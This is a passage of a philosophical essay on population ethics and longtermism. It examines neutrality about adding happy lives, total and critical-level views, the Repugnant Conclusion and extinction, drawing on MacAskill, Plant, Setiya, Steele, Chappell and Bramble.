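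The comparison between C and D is more open to challenge. Moving from C to D gives person 2 a bad life instead of a good one to make person 3, who already has a good life, much happier. Someone who cares about equality, or who gives priority to the worse off, could easily prefer C. Many of these people would prefer D if it made person 3 even happier, and neutrality without an upper limit would still imply that D is no better than A. But someone who thinks, like Vinding, that preventing suffering has special priority might say that no amount of extra happiness for person 3 makes up for giving person 2 a life not worth living.

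Gloor rejected the idea that C and D have a fixed ranking. He agreed that if the people in C already exist, we should try to turn C into D. But if we are planning a new planet and nobody exists yet, he thought either choice was defensible, and that adding the option of creating no one could change the ranking again. St Jules found the example "pretty compelling" as evidence against a single ranking of outcomes by goodness. He would rather give up that ranking than his view that happy lives add nothing, since he thinks ethics is mainly about what is better or worse from particular perspectives.

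Mogensen is more sympathetic to neutrality as part of a theory of what we ought to do, which need not rank outcomes as better or worse. A defender who wants to keep it as a claim about value has to reject at least one step of the argument, and could deny that B is better than A. Someone who thinks that adding happy people makes outcomes incomparable may be willing to do this, since B contains two new people. But then adding two people with good lives, which was supposed to be neutral, would prevent us from saying that the world is better without the miserable person.

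## What follows for the value of future lives

MacAskill concludes that if future people will live well enough, we should hope there are a great many of them. He writes that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good" (American edition, p. 201, quoted in Bramble (2023), *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*).

If we reject neutrality and accept that each extra happy person makes the world better, it follows fairly directly that a future with a thousand more happy generations is much better than one without them. Human extinction would then be a great loss even if it hurt nobody. But a future with twice as many happy lives is twice as good only if each new life adds as much as the one before, however many people there already are. The arguments against neutrality do not show that it does, since someone could accept them all and still think that extra lives add less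 and less as the population grows.

### The total view and a low critical level

The total view supplies the missing step, because every unit of wellbeing counts equally in its sum. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount for each person before adding up. If we add one person to a world without affecting anyone else, its value changes as follows:

| Wellbeing of the added person | Total view | Critical level of 1 | Critical level of 5 |
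|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4 | +3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The first life still makes the world better if the critical level is 1, though by less than on the total view, but it makes the world worse if the critical level is 5. Plant points out that a low critical level makes almost no practical difference, but the case for longtermism weakens as the level rises.

MacAskill argues for the total view partly by attacking its rivals. One rival ranks worlds by average wellbeing. If five billion people live in agony at −100, adding five billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, but nobody thinks this is an improvement. Critical-level views have a different problem, which *Book Review* mentions without proof. With a critical level of 5, adding 100 people at level 4 lowers the value of the world by 100, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by only 55. The view therefore implies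 that it would be better to create the one miserable person than the hundred happy ones. A lower critical level makes this implication milder but does not remove it.

MacAskill nevertheless accepts a "low but positive critical level" (p. 187), because he is not certain that the total view is right and gives some weight to other theories. Suppose you think there is a 75% chance that the total view is correct and a 25% chance that the correct view has a critical level of 2. A new life at level *w* adds *w* on the first view and *w* − 2 on the second. If both views measure value on the same scale, the expected value of the life is 0.75*w* + 0.25(*w* − 2) = *w* − 0.5, so you should act as if the critical level were 0.5.

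Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that maximising expected value across moral views increasingly favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false. For example, if everyone has a wellbeing level of 10 and we add people at level 5, the average falls by less than 5 points however many people we add, while the total rises by 5 points for each person. With enough added people, even a 1% credence in the total view is enough to outweigh the average view and favour adding them.

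That is also a reason to be suspicious of the method, since a theory can prevail because the stakes it claims are enormous rather than because it is plausible. Those who believe in parity also object that the method multiplies probabilities by values, which it can't do if a new life is on a par with no new life and so has no numerical value.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Five billion people at level 100 have 500 billion units of wellbeing in total, and so do 50 trillion people at level 0.01. On the total view, a population of more than 50 trillion people at level 0.01 would therefore be better than the five billion at level 100.

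Scott Alexander shows in *Book Review* that the same conclusion follows without assuming the total view. World A contains five billion people at a wellbeing level of 100. World B contains the same people, just as well off, plus another five billion at 80. World C contains the same ten billion people as B, all at 95, so wellbeing is more equal and higher on average than in B. If B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Repeating these moves leads to 20 billion people at 90, 40 billion at 85, and eventually a vast population at 0.01. Alexander suggests a trillion people for the last world, but that is too few, because every move raises total wellbeing and a trillion people at 0.01 have less in total than the people in A.

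A low critical level does not help much. If the level is 1, adding lives at 0.01 makes the world worse, but a large enough population at 1.01 would still be better than World A.

MacAskill is inclined to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement saying that if a theory implies the conclusion, that is not a decisive reason to reject the theory (p. 180). He also suggests that a life barely worth living might not be as bad as we imagine. Hyde (2023) complains that the only reason MacAskill gives for accepting the conclusion is that its premises are "close to indisputable". This would be a good reason if it were true, but anyone who accepts neutrality disputes the first step, from A to B. They can argue instead that the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence for neutrality.

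Alexander also refuses the first move, though not because of a theory. He admits that B looks better than A and that refusing it feels like giving something up. But he knows where the later moves lead, so he would keep World A. This is sensible if accepting B commits him to everything that follows, but it does not show which world is better. If B were the only alternative and nobody would ever propose C, he would not have this reason to refuse.

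Pressed for a principle, Alexander says that creating people whose wellbeing is below zero is always bad, and that creating people whose wellbeing is positive but below average is neutral or slightly bad. If creating people with below-average lives is slightly bad, and the badness adds up, creating enough moderately happy people is worse than creating one person who will be tortured. Alexander expects somebody to find a problem like this, and says he would then switch to other principles or refuse to extend any of them to infinity.

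### Plant's objections

Plant traces the problem to the book's first chapter, where MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because their existence depends on our choices. Plant doubts that we can benefit or harm someone who might never exist, and asks whether we can harm James Bond. In his view, MacAskill should have replaced the premise "future people count" with "hypothetical people count", which readers would have found harder to accept.

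The comparison with Bond is weak, as Plant partly concedes, because Bond is fictional and will never exist, whereas a hypothetical person may one day be as real as we are. Plant also accepts that if a particular person will exist, we should count them just like someone alive now. He doubts that creating a person does any good, but MacAskill can answer that a new life may improve the world without benefiting the person who lives it. Plant notes that the total view allows this, so his objection should mainly persuade people who already hold a person-affecting view.

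Plant's criticism of how MacAskill presents the argument is stronger. In the first chapter, MacAskill describes the premises of longtermism as simple and not particularly controversial. He introduces the total view, which Plant says many philosophers regard as a non-starter, much later and defends it in about four pages. Plant accepts that a book for general readers cannot do everything, but thinks it should have warned them that the argument may depend on a disputed view.

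One blogger, replying to Plant's review, argued that neutrality is not the "severe challenge" to longtermism that Plant had called it. Someone neutral about extra lives would move some effort away from dangers that threaten only extinction, but could still work to prevent a permanent tyranny. Southan (2022) describes a similar argument from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that if the future population will be large whatever we do, raising its average wellbeing could do enormous good, whether or not adding people is good in itself.

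Plant answered that he had said only that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism, not that longtermism is indefensible without extra lives. He added that most longtermists aim above all to prevent extinction so that many happy generations will exist. Plant and the blogger disagree less than their exchange suggests, since both accept that neutrality would change what longtermists should work on. The blogger also thought that MacAskill had treated the opposing views fairly, because readers of the whole book learn about neutrality, the non-identity problem and the Repugnant Conclusion. Chapter 8 does cover these topics, but that does not excuse how chapter 1 describes the premises.

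### Extinction if neutrality is true

The migraine argument does not refute Setiya's parity version of neutrality, which he thinks removes the reason to give extinction overriding importance. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present size, he calculates, there will be 8 trillion more people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should prefer it to saving a million people today. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and saving the million is clearly better.

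MacAskill is not committed to the utilitarian's choice. Bramble notes that MacAskill believes in rights that we may not violate for the greater good, and in special reasons to help people alive now. But MacAskill thinks that the trillions of people who could be born greatly raise the stakes, and Setiya denies this.

Richard Chappell, who defended Setiya on transitivity, thinks this position has unacceptable implications. Before anyone exists, a utopia is a very large number of possible happy lives, so neutrality implies that creating it would be no better than leaving a lifeless rock. Neutrality also deals with the Repugnant Conclusion less well than people hope, because it puts a utopia on a par with the vast population of barely worthwhile lives rather than above it.

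Chappell adds that a similar puzzle arises within a single life, when we ask whether an immensely long series of drab but slightly pleasant moments would be better for you than a century of bliss. Hardly anyone wants to be neutral about additional good moments in a life, because that would make an early death harmless. He suggests that whatever solves the puzzle within a life might also solve it for populations. Defenders of neutrality can reply that someone who dies early loses something, while someone who never exists does not, but they would still need a separate solution for the single life.

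Bramble tries to make the comparison with the barren rock easier to accept. He imagines a distant future in which everyone has the best life possible and humanity has nothing left to discover or achieve. The inhabitants unanimously decide to have no children, and humanity ends peacefully. Bramble finds nothing to regret in this, although it prevents trillions of happy lives. He concludes that the loss of such lives cannot be what makes other extinctions bad. He suggests that we think otherwise because extinction is extremely sad and we mistake its sadness for badness. Throwing away the treasured possessions of an old woman who has died without friends or family is also sad, but it does not make the world worse.

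Bramble's example is persuasive partly because the last generation agrees to stop having children. Most of us think that people may decide for themselves whether to have children, so we may have no objection to their decision even if a longer future would have been better. Bramble's second case avoids this problem. In it, waving a wand would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody can ever visit, and he thinks that someone who puts the wand down does nothing bad. But even if he is right about that person, it is much less obvious that a universe without those beings is just as good as one with them.

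### Greedy neutrality

Steele presses Broome's objection to parity, that neutral additions can cancel real gains and losses to other people. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy". Steele illustrates it with four outcomes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

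E is D with a happy person added, so neutrality implies that neither is better. The same holds for F and G. But F seems better than E, because the same three people exist in both, and in F their wellbeing is more equal and totals 9 rather than 8.

In F, person 2 has 3 instead of the 4 they have in D, and person 3 comes into existence. F is better than E, so if D were better than F, D would also be better than E. Neutrality rules that out, so F is not worse than D. But G, in which person 2 suffers the same loss and nobody is added, is plainly worse than D. Adding a person therefore cancels a loss to someone else, even though neutrality was supposed to mean that adding a person makes no difference by itself.

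In the move from G to E, person 2 rises from level 3 to level 4, and person 3 comes into existence at level 1. If E were better than G, then F, which is better than E, would also be better than G. Neutrality rules that out too, so E is not better than G. Without person 3, the gain to person 2 would have produced D, which is clearly better than G, so in this case the added life cancels a gain.

Greed does protect Setiya from another of Chappell's objections, that neutrality implies a good enough party for everyone alive today would more than make up for the extinction of all future generations. That may be true if possible people count for nothing. But if future lives can cancel losses, they can cancel the loss of the party, so the party followed by extinction need not be the better outcome.

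Broome argued that if the population change caused by global warming is neutral, we must expect it to cancel out the harm warming does, and conclude that warming is probably not bad. Steele thinks this is too quick, because neutrality about additions can be combined with the total view for populations of the same size. On that version, new lives cancel a loss only if they contain enough wellbeing to make up for it. For example, if person 3 in F were at 0.5 instead of 3, F would be worse than D. But this helps only if warming increases the population. If warming reduces it, the comparison is like the one between E and G. Person 2 is worse off in G and person 3 never exists, yet G is not worse than E.

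This creates a problem for Setiya's own view of extinction. He writes that most of us think world peace is better than a war that kills 99% of humanity, and that such a war is better than extinction. Steele points out that under neutrality, peace is not even better than extinction. Peace is far better for everyone alive now, but it also brings countless new people into existence, and their existence can cancel that gain however good their lives are. She thinks this is arguably the most disturbing implication of neutrality. It is also a stronger objection to Setiya than Chappell's point about the barren rock, because he could accept that point but can hardly accept that peace is no better than the death of everyone.

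He could avoid this by putting an upper limit on the range of neutral lives. Steele returned to the subject in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. According to *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, a student's response to that chapter, Steele contrasts neutrality without an upper limit with a moderate version whose limit is not far above zero. On the moderate version, a future full of people whose lives are above the limit would make the world better, so peace could be better than extinction. But this gives MacAskill most of what he wants, since he hopes for a large future only if the people in it will live well.

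Neutrality without a ceiling does not protect present people from longtermism's demands either. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Steele explains that enough future lives could offset extreme hardship for present people, though not outweigh it. We would not have to accept the hardship for those lives, but we could not say that accepting it made the world worse. She thinks critics of longtermism should instead ask whether we ever face such choices. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, reaches a similar conclusion from several impossibility results. He suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has worse implications than accepting it, and that its opponents would do better to appeal to facts about the world.

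### Having children

If happy lives make the world better, it seems to follow that having a happy child is usually good. MacAskill accepts this. *Book Review* quotes a passage from the last chapter in which he lists having children, political activism and spreading good ideas as personal decisions with particularly high impact.

In an online exchange with Chappell, a critic of longtermism's politics objected that this view moralises procreation. Moral views about having children have long contributed to the subordination of women, so the critic expected feminists to worry about an influential movement that teaches people they can do good by having children, even if longtermists don't criticise anyone who stays childless.

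Chappell agreed that people should regard having children as good, but thought that the decision, like donating a kidney, should be entirely up to the individual. He also argued that if people have responded badly to a truth in the past, we should reject the bad response and not the truth.

His reply successfully defends MacAskill's claim about value, but it does not fully answer the critic, who was asking what happens when an influential movement promotes that claim. Societies have often pressed women to have children, as they have rarely pressed anyone to give up a kidney. Calling having children good rather than obligatory would not necessarily relieve the pressure on women.
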